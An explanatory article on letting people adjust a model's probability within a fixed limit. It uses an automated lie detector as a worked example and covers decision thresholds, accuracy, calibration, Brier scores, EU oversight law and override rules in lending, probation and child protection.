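# Letting People Adjust a Model's Probability Within a Fixed Limit

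## How a model's probability becomes a decision

Bounded adjustment combines a statistical model's estimate with a person's judgment. The model estimates the probability that, for example, a borrower will default or a traveller is lying. A person who has looked at the same case may then move that probability up or down by no more than a fixed limit. With a limit of 0.10, or ten percentage points, a probability of 0.55 can become anything from 0.45 to 0.65. The usual alternative is full override, where the person sees the model's figure and may replace it with any value. Under both methods, the final probability must still be turned into a decision.

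### From text to label

Lie detection is a convenient example because the input is just text. In *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) built a lie detector for short statements about people's plans for the coming week. Some participants described a real plan, while others pretended that a stranger's plan was their own.

In one of the researchers' examples, someone writes about a trip to London and mentions taking the tube into town from Stansted Airport. Word-counting software sorts the statement's words into 93 categories and calculates how much of the text falls into each. The rest of the detector uses only these 93 numbers, not the text itself. They go into a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, each of which is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the numbers. The researchers trained the trees on 1,313 statements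 they already knew to be true or false. The probability of deception is the share of trees that classify the statement as deceptive, so if 42% of them do, the probability is 0.42.

To turn a probability into a decision, a model that sorts cases into classes (a classifier) needs a decision threshold, the probability at or above which a case goes into the positive class. Here "positive" means deceptive, because the detector looks for deception. With a threshold of 0.50, our traveller's 0.42 becomes the label "truthful".

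*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, calls the classification threshold a decision parameter, not a model parameter, and recommends 0.50 only where the two classes are about equally common and the two kinds of error are about equally harmful. Let B be the benefit of flagging a liar, H the harm of flagging an honest person, and p the probability of deception. Flagging is worthwhile when pB ≥ (1 − p)H, or equivalently when p ≥ H/(H + B). The threshold should therefore be 0.50 if B and H are equal, and 0.75 if wrongly flagging an honest traveller does three times as much harm as catching a liar does good.

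Medical decisions often use a low threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model called ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often recommend a threshold of 0.10 for advanced surgery, which amounts to treating the benefit of that surgery for a woman with cancer as nine times its harm to a woman without. Kleinberg and Verschuere had no such stakes to weigh, and they set the threshold for human judges' ratings at 52 on a 100-point scale, their figure for chance level.

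### Ten statements

The table lists ten invented statements, five deceptive and five truthful. The threshold is 0.50. The Stansted traveller is number 8. The last column gives the squared difference between the probability and the true answer, which is 1 for deceptive and 0 for truthful.

| Statement | Probability of deception | Truth | Label | Label right? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
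| 1 | 0.90 | deceptive | deceptive | yes | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.80 | deceptive | deceptive | yes | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.70 | deceptive | deceptive | yes | 0.090 |
| 4 | 0.65 | truthful | deceptive | no | 0.423 |
| 5 | 0.58 | truthful | deceptive | no | 0.336 |
| 6 | 0.55 | deceptive | deceptive | yes | 0.203 |
| 7 | 0.45 | truthful | truthful | yes | 0.203 |
| 8 | 0.42 | deceptive | truthful | no | 0.336 |
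| 9 | 0.30 | truthful | truthful | yes | 0.090 |
| 10 | 0.10 | truthful | truthful | yes | 0.010 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases labeled correctly, here seven out of ten, or 0.70. The true positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of liars labeled "deceptive", here four out of five, or 0.80. The true negative rate, or specificity, is the share of honest people labeled "truthful", here three out of five, or 0.60.

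If the threshold rises to 0.75, only statements 1 and 2 still count as deceptive. Accuracy is still 0.70, but the true positive rate drops to 0.40 and the true negative rate climbs to 1.00. Two detectors can therefore have the same accuracy even though one wrongly flags two in five honest people and the other flags no honest people but misses most of the liars. Studies of human adjustment need to report both rates because a person who shifts every case towards "truthful" can change who gets hurt without changing the accuracy much.

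Accuracy is also misleading when one class is rare. If ten travellers in a thousand are lying, a detector that labels everybody truthful is right 99% of the time but catches no liars. A detector with the rates from the table (0.80 and 0.60) would catch eight of the ten liars but also flag 396 of the 990 honest travellers, so only about 2% of the people it flagged would be lying. Kleinberg and Verschuere also raise this problem, noting that few people in large-scale screening are of interest and that the error rates of current lie detection, human or automated, are too high for such use.

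Unlike the measures so far, AUC, short for "area under the curve", doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Five liars and five honest people make 25 pairs. The liar has the higher probability in 20 of them, so the AUC is 0.80. Three of the other five pairs involve the Stansted statement, which scores below honest statements 4, 5 and 7.

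Calibration concerns the size of a model's probabilities, which AUC ignores because it uses only their order. In a well-calibrated model, about 70% of the cases given 0.7 turn out positive. To check calibration, an evaluator groups cases with similar probabilities and compares each group's average probability with the share that turned out positive. The top five statements in the table average 0.73, and three of them (60%) are deceptive. The bottom five average 0.36, and two (40%) are deceptive. These probabilities may be a little too extreme, but a real check needs far more data, because in a group of five a single case moves the share by 20 percentage points. A model can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues report that when researchers tested ADNEX on 894 new patients, its AUC was 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities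 implied. Calibration matters for decisions because the formula for the threshold assumes that p is the actual chance that a case is positive.

The Brier score reflects some of both properties. It is the average of the squared gaps in the last column, which is 0.174 here. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is zero. Someone who answered 0.50 every time would score 0.25.

Halving every probability in the table changes the accuracy and the Brier score but not the AUC. The AUC is still 0.80 because the order is the same. The highest probability is now 0.45, so every statement falls below the threshold and accuracy drops to 0.50. The Brier score rises to 0.25, no better than that of the person who always answers 0.50.

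### Why put a person after the model

When a detector makes three mistakes in ten, an obvious remedy is to have a person check its work. Organisations and courts want this partly so that a human can answer for a decision that hurts someone. European law also limits decisions made without human involvement. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people a right not to face a decision with legal or similarly significant effects that rests solely on automated processing. Producing a probability can itself count as such a decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about a woman whose loan application failed after a negative report from a credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

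The EU's AI Act goes further for systems that it classes as high-risk, which include lie detectors at borders. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* gives the example of an officer who receives a "supplementary credibility indicator" while interviewing a traveller. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the Act's text as of July 2026, requires that the people overseeing such a system be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The rules for this group of systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. A hard limit on adjustment seems hard to reconcile with that requirement, unless the officer can set the score aside in some other way.

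*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that a person who rubber-stamps a model's output provides no meaningful oversight, even with a formal role in the decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of police in Durham, England, who used a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. *Humanwashing* (2026) discusses a concern from earlier criticism that a human overseer can give an agency cover to adopt a flawed algorithm and then escape accountability for the harm.

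A better reason for involving a person is that people may know things that are missing from the model's input. For example, a reader who knows that the London Underground doesn't run to Stansted has good grounds to doubt statement 8, but the 93 word counts can't reveal the error. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument about content moderation, where a message may be ironic or refer to an event outside the platform. A current language model would easily spot the Stansted error, but it would still have only the text to work from. The border officer can see the traveller's ticket, and even a better model can't use that information if nobody has entered it into the system. Private information is something true and relevant that the person knows about the case and that isn't available to the model.

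Punzi and colleagues note that people are especially likely to distrust systems that work with little or no human control, and that some people refuse to use an algorithm while others rely on it too much. An organisation may therefore add a human reviewer mainly so that staff and the public will accept the system, whatever the effect on the error rate.

### The trouble with full control

None of these reasons shows that the final decisions will be better. The EDPS says that one flawed assumption about oversight is that systems combining human and machine work better, and average results from experiments support this criticism. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. But where the experiments had also measured the AI alone (171 comparisons), the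 combination did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations.

That analysis left out simple classifiers like the lie detector above. The same researchers' 2024 analysis is more relevant here because it covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. It found a loss of 0.23. Such averages combine opposite results, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) separates using the 2024 data. The combination gained 0.46 when the person was stronger than the AI, but lost 0.54 relative to the AI alone when the AI was stronger. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) quotes figures for one task in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%.

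On this evidence, lie detection looks like a bad case for letting people adjust the model. In the research that Kleinberg and Verschuere review, people distinguish lies from truths with about chance accuracy, while automated methods reach 64% to 80%. But someone who would do badly on all ten statements might still be right about the Stansted one, and correcting that label would raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80. The outcome depends on whether people step in mostly where they know something or also where they only have a feeling.

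Under full override, a reader can correct the model's label for statement 8, but can just as freely change its correct labels for statements 1, 2 and 3 to "truthful". A reader who believed every statement would label all ten "truthful", bringing accuracy down to 0.50 and the true positive rate to zero.

One way to address this is to limit how far a reader can move the probability. With a limit of 0.10, statement 1 can fall no lower than 0.80, so even a gullible reader cannot change its label. Statement 8 can rise to 0.52, just enough to correct its label. But the limit can also prevent a correction. Statement 4 is honest and starts at 0.65, so it can fall only to 0.55 and keeps its wrong label even if the reader has proof.

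Whether that is a good trade depends on what bounded adjustment is compared with. Comparing it with full override shows whether the restriction helps, given that a person will be involved anyway. If people mostly make the model's predictions worse, any rule that reduces their influence will look good in this comparison. Comparing bounded adjustment with the model alone is a more demanding test, because the person has to improve on the model. Comparing tight limits with loose ones covers the range between these two, since a limit of zero is the model alone and a limit of 1 is full override. Kleinberg and Verschuere tested a ten-point limit against both full override and the model alone, but they tried no other limit.

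## What counts as a bounded adjustment

Let p be the model's probability for a case, q the final probability and c the limit. A design is a bounded adjustment if the person may choose any q between 0 and 1 that satisfies

|q − p| ≤ c

The difference q − p is the shift. With c = 0.10 and p = 0.95, q can be anything from 0.85 to 1.00. The person can then lower the model's probability by up to 0.10 but raise it by at most 0.05, because a probability can't exceed 1.

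The rule limits only the size of each adjustment. A person may adjust every case or none, and the limit is the same whether they know a great deal about a case or have only a hunch.

### What the designer has to choose

The first choice is the width of the limit, which means little without the scale it applies to. Kleinberg and Verschuere's limit was ten points of probability. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested limits of 10, 5 and 2 percentiles, which applied to forecasts of high school students' ranks on a maths test rather than to probabilities. The model in that study was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, so even the widest limit was too narrow to correct a typical error completely.

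A limit can also differ by direction. Under NC DHHS's *SDM® Risk Assessment* (2025), the manual for child protection workers in North Carolina, a caseworker may override a family's scored risk level (low, moderate or high) by one level up or down with a supervisor's approval. The form in the South Australia Department for Child Protection's *SDM initial risk assessment for abuse neglect policy procedures manual* has the same three levels but permits only upward overrides. For probabilities, the general rule is p − a ≤ q ≤ p + b, and setting a to zero gives the South Australian version. An upward-only limit makes sense if the agency fears missing a child in danger much more than intervening needlessly. But a caseworker who knows that a family is safer than its scored level can't use the override to lower it.

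When an output has several components, the designer can limit the adjustment to each component, the total adjustment, or both. The credit rating agency Fitch limits both when it rates governments, according to the United Nations Development Programme's *Fitch Rating*. A statistical model produces a rating, and analysts may then move it by up to two notches either way in each category of their assessment, but by no more than three notches overall. If they raised the rating by two notches in each of two categories, the overall limit would reduce the total increase from four notches to three.

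A designer can show people the permitted range, as Kleinberg and Verschuere did with a green area on a slider, or let people answer freely and trim the answer afterwards, so that someone who enters 0.20 when the model gave 0.58 ends up at 0.48. Both versions allow the same final values, but people may end up at different ones. Someone with mild doubts might enter 0.50 on an unmarked slider, which trimming would leave unchanged, but move only halfway to the edge of a green area, to 0.53. Trimming the answers from an old study that let people fully override the model is therefore a poor way to predict what people would do with a visible limit.

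The starting point matters too. Kleinberg and Verschuere's slider began at the model's probability, whereas people judging without the model began at 50. Dietvorst and colleagues compared two groups whose forecasts they did not cap. Participants who saw the model's forecast for each student and could use it as they liked were an average of 8.18 percentiles away from it, compared with 18.66 for those who did not see it. So when a design both shows the model's figure and limits the shift, the limit may be only part of the reason people stay close to the model.

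Finally, the limit can apply to each judge or to an average of several. Kleinberg and Verschuere limited each judge and then averaged about three judgments per statement. The average of numbers within c of p is also within c of p, so the final probability stayed within the limit too. But when three judgments are averaged, one judge can move the result by at most c/3. The Stansted traveller in the table of ten statements has a probability of 0.42, which has to rise by 0.08 to reach the threshold of 0.50. If one judge notices the mistake about the tube and moves the full ten points while the other two leave the slider alone, the average is about 0.45 and the wrong label stays. If the limit applied only to the average, that judge could move the slider further and make up for the other two.

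### Designs that are easy to confuse with it

Five other arrangements also put a person and a model on the same case or the same caseload:

- Advice the person may ignore: the person makes the decision, and the model's output is only something to consult. In an earlier experiment that Kleinberg and Verschuere describe, people saw a hotel review along with a model's verdict on whether it was fake, and then gave their own.
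- Full override: the model's output stands unless the person replaces it, and the replacement can be anything. Under the San Luis Obispo County Probation Department's *LS/CMI General/Override Procedure* (2019), a Californian probation officer with a supervisor's approval can move an offender from high risk straight to low.
- A quota: the person may change only a certain number of cases, but each by any amount. One group in Dietvorst and colleagues' study could overrule the model on 10 of 20 students.
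- A minimum size for changes: the person must either leave the output alone or change it by at least a set amount. With a minimum of 10 units, a planner who receives a sales forecast of 100 may enter 112 but not 104.
- Referral of uncertain cases: the model decides the clear cases, and a person decides the others without a limit. A website might send its moderators only the posts that its model is unsure about.

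Advice and full override look identical in the notation, since q can be anything from 0 to 1 in both, but they differ when the person does nothing. Under full override the model's probability becomes the final one, while under advice there is no decision until the person makes one.

Punzi and colleagues define human oversight as a choice between accepting the model's prediction and rejecting it. A bounded adjustment doesn't fit that definition well, because someone who changes a probability from 0.80 to 0.72 has done neither. It doesn't fit their "learn to abstain" category either, where a rule assigns each prediction to the machine or the person, because both contribute to every final probability in a bounded adjustment.

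Some quotas can be exceeded, but doing so triggers a review. The Minnesota Department of Corrections' draft *Statewide Risk and Needs Assessment Policy* calls for further investigation if staff override the risk tool in more than 10 percent of cases. The draft doesn't limit the size of a change, so an agency could stay below 10 percent while moving every offender whose score it overrides from the lowest risk level to the highest.

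Referral can closely resemble bounded adjustment. Suppose a rule sends people every statement with a probability between 0.40 and 0.60. In the table of ten, those are statements 5 to 8, the same four whose labels people can change under a limit of 0.10. But a person who receives the Stansted statement by referral can set its probability to 0.99, while under the limit they can raise it only to 0.52. Bounded adjustment also takes more reading, because somebody has to read all ten statements.

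### How much evidence ten points allows

A fixed limit in probability is not a fixed limit in evidence. To see why, it helps to work with odds. The odds of p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.50 means odds of 1, 0.60 means 1.5, and 0.90 means 9. Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence as a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the chance of finding it in a positive case divided by the chance of finding it in a negative one. Suppose 6% of liars, but only 2% of honest travellers, make a mistake like the one about Stansted (both figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is then 3 in favour of deception. The traveller's probability of 0.42 corresponds to odds of 0.72. The mistake raises the odds to 2.17, a probability of 0.68. A reader with a ten-point limit can go only to 0.52, which is equivalent to giving the mistake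 a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

If the model had given the statement a probability of 0.90, the same mistake would justify raising it to 0.96, which the limit would allow. So the reader can give this clue its full weight when the model was already nearly sure, but only some of its weight when the model was undecided.

The calculation assumes that the model's probability is well calibrated and that the 6% and 2% hold among statements that look alike to the model. If the second assumption fails, the reader may count the same evidence twice. For example, someone who distrusts a statement because it rarely uses the word "I" is probably relying on evidence that the detector's word counts already include.

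The table shows how much a limit of 0.10 allows at different starting points. The last column gives an alternative limit on the odds.

| Model's probability | Range with a limit of 0.10 | Largest factor by which odds can rise | Largest factor by which odds can fall | Range with a limit of 1.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.15 | 3.4 | no bound | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 0.14 to 0.27 |
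| 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.73 to 0.86 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 to 1.00 | no bound | 2.3 | 0.86 to 0.93 |

A move from 0.50 to 0.60 multiplies the odds by 1.5, and a move from 0.05 to 0.15 multiplies them by about 3.4. A move from 0.90 to 1.00 makes the odds infinite. No finite amount of evidence justifies that move, but a person can make it by moving a slider slightly.

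A designer who wants to limit evidence directly can use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so a piece of evidence with a given likelihood ratio moves every case by the same distance, wherever it starts. The limit becomes

|log-odds(q) − log-odds(p)| ≤ ln K

The person may adjust the model's probability, p, as if they had evidence no stronger than K to 1 in either direction. The lowest permitted probability is p/(p + K(1 − p)), and the highest is Kp/(Kp + 1 − p). With K = 3, the person could move the Stansted traveller to 0.68, exactly as far as the evidence in the example justifies. With K = 1.5, the range at 0.50 is the same as under the ten-point limit, and it is narrower at every other probability in the table.

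The choice of scale probably made little difference to most of the lie-detection experiment. The model gave 180 of the 325 statements a probability between 0.40 and 0.60, where a ten-point adjustment changes the odds by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6. The choice would matter much more in real screening, where most probabilities should be tiny. If a model gives a traveller a probability of 0.01, a ten-point limit lets an officer lower it to zero or raise it to 0.11, which multiplies the odds by about 12.

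A limit on the odds is harder to explain to the people using it, because the permitted range changes width from case to case. It also prevents any adjustment when the model gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, whatever K is. A random forest produces such values whenever all its trees agree. To allow adjustments in these cases, the designer would first have to move the probabilities slightly inward, for example to 0.01 and 0.99.

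### Borderline cases

A limit well below 1 can still allow a full override. If a model's probabilities all lie between 0.30 and 0.70, a limit of 0.70 lets the person change any of them to 0 or 1, so calling this a bounded adjustment would be misleading.

A limit that rules out only values nobody would have chosen is a less clear case. It still counts, because the definition concerns what people may do, though one would expect the same results as under full override. But the limit might itself change how people behave. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first study, people who could adjust freely moved the forecasts by 8.18 percentiles on average, which is within a limit of 10, while those who worked under that limit moved them by only 4.71. The comparison is imperfect, because the second group had chosen to use the model, and an average of 8.18 can include many adjustments above 10. A study can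 partly settle whether the limit constrained people by reporting how many judgments fell right at the edge of the permitted range.

Rules for adjusting risk categories are also hard to classify. A rule that lets a caseworker move a family by one level is a bounded adjustment in the broad sense, because it fixes the largest permitted change to the model's output. But it limits the change in category rather than in probability, and with only three levels the limit is weak. A caseworker in North Carolina can move a moderate-risk family to either of the other levels, so the rule allows full override for those families. It only prevents discretionary moves between low and high. A family that scores low can still be rated high, because the manual requires a high rating, whatever the score, under four conditions, such as the death of a child from abuse or neglect.

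A one-level change can also correspond to different numbers of points. On the neglect scale that NC DHHS uses, scores from −1 to 1 are low, 2 to 4 moderate and 5 to 11 high. If the abuse scale doesn't put the family any higher, lowering a family from 2 points to "low" is equivalent to removing one point, while lowering a family from 11 points to "moderate" is equivalent to removing seven.

In practice, people may make smaller changes than the bands allow. In *Betting Against the Odds*, Frechette and Lussier (2021) examined overrides of a Quebec offender assessment tool that sorts scores into five levels. They cite an earlier study of 1,770 sex offenders in which overrides tended to occur when the score was right next to a cut-off. A change of one level may then reflect a disagreement about only a point or two. Another study they cite found this tendency near cut-offs only for downward changes.

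The last borderline case is a shift that the rule allows but that cannot change the decision, such as lowering statement 1 from 0.90 to 0.80. This is a bounded adjustment because the probability changes, and the squared gap for that statement grows from 0.01 to 0.04. But if the border officer sees only the label, the adjustment makes no difference to what the officer sees. The label can change only in reachable cases, those whose probability is no further from the threshold than the limit. With a limit of 0.02, none of the ten statements is reachable, so the accuracy would stay at 0.70 whatever the reader did.

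The same shift can matter if someone uses the probabilities to rank travellers. Suppose the officer has time to question only the traveller with the highest score. The reader determines who is questioned by lowering statement 1 to 0.80 and raising statement 2 to 0.90, although both labels stay the same.

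## What a limit does to accuracy

A limit lets a person change only some of the model's decisions. Its effect on accuracy depends on how often the model and the person are each right in those cases.

### Which decisions can change

Let t be the decision threshold. A case below the threshold can change label if p + c ≥ t, and a case at or above it can change if p − c < t. The reachable cases are therefore those with

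t − c ≤ p < t + c

With a threshold of 0.50 and a limit of 0.10, a person can change the classification only if the model's probability is at least 0.40 and below 0.60. A probability of exactly 0.60 can be lowered only to 0.50, which still counts as positive.

Each reachable case that the model gets wrong is a chance for a helpful flip, a human change that makes a wrong decision right. Each one it gets right is a chance for a harmful flip. Let A be the accuracy of the model alone on N cases, W the number of reachable wrong decisions and R the number of reachable right ones. Then

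A − R/N ≤ accuracy with the limit ≤ A + W/N

In the table of ten statements, a limit of 0.10 lets people reverse the model's answers to statements 5 to 8. The model gets two of these right and two wrong, so its accuracy of 0.70 can fall to 0.50 or rise to 0.90. Widening the limit to 0.20 adds statement 4, which the model gets wrong, and statement 9, which it gets right. Accuracy can then range from 0.40 to 1.00.

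Helpful flips can never outnumber the model's mistakes. *Bounds for rating override rates* (Tasche, 2012) applies this idea to banks, where credit experts may override a statistical model's proposed rating for a borrower. The paper estimates what share of the proposed ratings is unavoidably wrong and treats that share as a ceiling on the override rate. If the experts override more often, either they are making correct ratings wrong or the model is worse than the bank thought. Limiting the size of changes lowers this ceiling, because people can then correct only the mistakes that a change within the limit can flip. For the ten statements, the ceiling drops from three helpful flips to two.

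### Why the same judge can help and harm

For example, a calibrated model might decide 1,000 cases using a threshold of 0.50. In 400 of them, the near cases, its probability is 0.05 from the threshold (0.45 or 0.55), and it is right 55% of the time. In the other 600, the far cases, its probability is 0.30 from the threshold (0.20 or 0.80), and it is right 80% of the time. The model therefore makes 220 + 480 = 700 correct decisions, an accuracy of 70%.

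A judge now forms an opinion on every case and, where the rules allow, moves the probability far enough to make the label match that opinion. With a limit of 0.10, the judge can do this only in the 400 near cases. The table gives the expected number of correct decisions for a judge who guesses and for one who is right 65% of the time on both kinds of case.

| Design | Near cases right (of 400) | Far cases right (of 600) | Accuracy |
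|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 220 | 480 | 70% |
| Guessing judge, limit of 0.10 | 200 | 480 | 68% |
| Guessing judge, full override | 200 | 300 | 50% |
| 65% judge, limit of 0.10 | 260 | 480 | 74% |
| 65% judge, full override | 260 | 390 | 65% |

The 65% judge is more accurate than the model on the near cases and less accurate on the far ones. In the near cases, this judge corrects 117 of the model's 180 mistakes and overturns 77 of its 220 correct labels, a net gain of 40. In the far cases, the judge would correct 78 mistakes but overturn 168 correct labels, a net loss of 90. Under full override, the system therefore makes 50 fewer correct decisions than the model alone. The limit blocks every change to the far cases, including the 78 corrections, so the system makes 40 more correct decisions than the model alone.

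This judge changes 194 labels under the limit, although it could correct only 180 mistakes. So an override rate above the ceiling means that some changes are harmful, but the changes may still improve accuracy overall.

For these 1,000 cases, using the model alone is most accurate if the judge is right less than 55% of the time. Letting the judge adjust the probability within the limit is most accurate between 55% and 80%, and full override is most accurate above 80%. If a judge were right 85% of the time everywhere, the system would be right 82% of the time with the limit and 85% without it.

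There is a general rule behind these figures. When a calibrated model has a threshold of 0.50, it is right with probability 0.50 + d on a case at distance d from the threshold. Handing that case to a judge who is right with probability a changes the expected accuracy by

a − (0.50 + d)

which is a gain only if d is smaller than a − 0.50. For a judge who is equally accurate everywhere, the best limit is therefore a − 0.50, or 0.15 for the 65% judge. A judge who is right 60% of the time should get ten points, and one who guesses should get none. The rule also caps the damage from guessing. Each reachable case is at most c from the threshold, so with a ten-point limit a guessing judge can't cost more than ten percentage points of accuracy, even if every case is reachable.

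Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, get a related result for systems that refer uncertain cases to a reviewer. They assume that the reviewer never makes mistakes, so a review is worth min(p, 1 − p), the model's chance of being wrong, which is highest at 0.50 and never negative. If the reviewer does make mistakes, their error rate must be subtracted from that value, and the result is negative when p is far enough from 0.50, which is the reason for a limit. Muric and Minton also report that their record-matching system gives most pairs of records a probability near 0 or 1. With a model like that, a ten-point limit around 0.50 would leave people almost nothing to decide.

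The weak point in this analysis is its assumption that a judge is equally accurate on every statement. If the statements that confuse the model also confuse people, the limit gives people control over the cases they judge least accurately. The result depends on the judge's accuracy in the cases they can control, and their overall accuracy can be a poor guide to that.

### Squared error

Accuracy takes no notice of a shift that leaves the label alone, but the Brier score counts every shift. Let y be the outcome (1 or 0), e = y − p the model's error on a case, and s the shift. The new squared gap is

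(e − s)² = e² − 2se + s²

The old one was e². Averaging the difference over all cases gives

change in Brier score = mean of s² − 2 × mean of (s × e)

When people move probabilities, they add the mean of s² to the mean squared error. They can offset this increase only if their shifts tend to go up for cases that turn out positive and down for the others.

Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, use this identity to compare a small economic forecasting model with a larger one that contains extra variables. Useless extra variables still add noise to the larger model's forecasts, which raises its expected squared error. Clark and West therefore subtract the mean squared difference between the two sets of forecasts from the larger model's mean squared error before testing whether the variables help. The same correction could show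 that a judge's shifts contained useful information even if they were too big to improve the score.

Shifts that carry no information are unrelated to the model's errors, and a calibrated model's errors average zero, so the expected mean of s × e is zero. These shifts therefore add only the mean of s² to the expected mean squared error. That mean can't exceed c², so with a limit of 0.10 they add at most 0.01.

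In the 1,000-case example, the model's Brier score is 0.195. A judge who moves each probability ten points up or down by tossing a coin worsens the score to 0.205. With full override, a judge who uses the coin to answer 0 or 1 worsens it to 0.50. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) suggests that an organisation might reduce how far experts can override the algorithm where they seem to add nothing to the available data.

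The bound of 0.01 doesn't apply to people who are reliably wrong. Someone who always moved the model's probability ten points away from the truth would raise the score from 0.195 to 0.283, while someone who always moved it ten points towards the truth would lower the score to 0.127.

A person can improve a calibrated model's forecasts without seeing more data, but only by telling apart cases to which the model gives the same probability. Calibration concerns groups of cases, as *Random Forest Calibration* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2025) illustrates with a football forecast. If home teams win 60% of their matches, a forecaster who gives every home team a 60% chance is perfectly calibrated but not very useful. A rule such as "take five points off everything above 0.70" can't improve a calibrated model's expected Brier score, because it treats all cases with the same probability alike.

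The 65% judge can do this. Moving every case ten points towards their own opinion lowers the Brier score from 0.195 to about 0.182. Even the shifts in the far cases help, although none of them changes a label. This follows from Bayes' rule. If the opinion is independent of what the model knows, its likelihood ratio is 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9. When the model's probability is 0.80, this justifies moving to 0.88 if the judge thinks the case is positive and to 0.68 if not. The opinion therefore justifies a shift of roughly ten points, but it isn't strong enough to overturn the label. Full override does harm because it lets the judge overturn the label anyway.

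A study of chest X-rays shows that people's opinions can be useful even when letting them overrule an algorithm works poorly. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) examined 500 X-rays and eight algorithms that looked for a partly or fully collapsed lung. It treated the majority view of five radiologists as the truth and used three other radiologists as the human judges. All eight algorithms reported the condition in 148 of the X-rays. The published rates imply that 106 of these patients had it and 42 did not. The table shows what would have happened if each judge's label had replaced the algorithms' label in those 148 cases.

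| Radiologist | Helpful flips (of 42) | Harmful flips (of 106) | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 17 | +1 |
| 2 | 20 | 29 | −9 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | +1 |

On accuracy, the radiologists contributed almost nothing. But the condition was present in 72% of the 148 patients and in only 49% of the 35 whom radiologist 1 cleared, so that opinion was informative. Imagine a calibrated model that gave all 148 patients a probability of 0.72. Taking ten points off for those 35 patients would lower their average squared gap by about 0.037 and leave all their labels positive. Alur and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider groups of cases that a whole class of algorithms can't tell apart, and a formula that gives the human prediction its best weight within each group. Compared with any algorithm in the class, the formula reduces the squared error by at least four times the squared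 covariance between the human prediction and the outcome, apart from a small approximation term. (Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together.)

A limit also has an advantage over full override when the model is nearly right. The target is the probability supported by all the evidence, including the person's. If the target is within c of p, it lies inside the permitted range, so moving a person's answer from outside the range to the nearest edge always brings it closer to the target. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) analyses the reverse design, in which a person sets the range and the algorithm's output moves to the nearest edge. In that design, the restriction improves results when the loss from ranges that miss the right value is small compared with the algorithm's loss. With the roles reversed, a limit is better than full override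 if the loss from people's unrestricted answers would be large enough to outweigh the loss from cases in which the model is off by more than c.

### Rankings and uniform shifts

Suppose that case A has a higher probability than case B. The person can do most to reverse their order by lowering A by c and raising B by c. That puts B ahead only if

p(A) − p(B) < 2c

With a limit of 0.10, two cases can swap places only if their probabilities are less than 0.20 apart. This also limits how far adjustments can move the AUC, the share of pairs in which the positive case scores higher than the negative one. In the table of ten, nine of the 25 pairs of a liar and an honest person are close enough to swap. The model orders five of these correctly and four incorrectly, so an AUC of 0.80 can drop to 0.60 or rise to 0.96. Some of these swaps, such as statement 4 overtaking statement 2, involve cases whose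 labels are locked.

If the person shifts every case by the same amount s, no pair changes order and the AUC stays the same. The final label is positive when p + s ≥ t, which is the same condition as p ≥ t − s. Lowering every probability by 0.10 therefore has exactly the same effect on the labels as raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60. (Near 0 and 1 the equivalence can break down, because probabilities that hit the end of the scale become tied.)

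For the ten statements, that shift clears honest statement 5 but also deceptive statement 6. The true positive rate falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the true negative rate rises from 0.60 to 0.80, and accuracy stays at 0.70. An agency that wants this tradeoff can get it by changing one number, without paying people to read the statements. Paying them is worthwhile only if they treat some cases differently from others.

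### Rare events

A limit of ten percentage points can be loose even though it is small compared with the full scale from 0 to 1. If the decision threshold is 0.05, a person can raise any unflagged case over the threshold and clear any flagged case below 0.15.

Corporate lending is a setting of this kind. According to figures Tasche quotes from the rating agency Moody's, about 4.9% of speculative-grade borrowers defaulted each year between 1983 and 2010, compared with about 0.1% of investment-grade ones. With a ten-point limit, an analyst could lower an average speculative-grade borrower's default probability to zero, below the investment-grade average, or roughly triple it to 14.9%.

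High probabilities are uncommon when the event is rare, and good calibration makes them even less common. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) describes a random forest trained on undersampled data, from which the researchers had removed many cases of the more common class. The model's highest probability was 0.952 before a correction for the removed cases and 0.373 after it.

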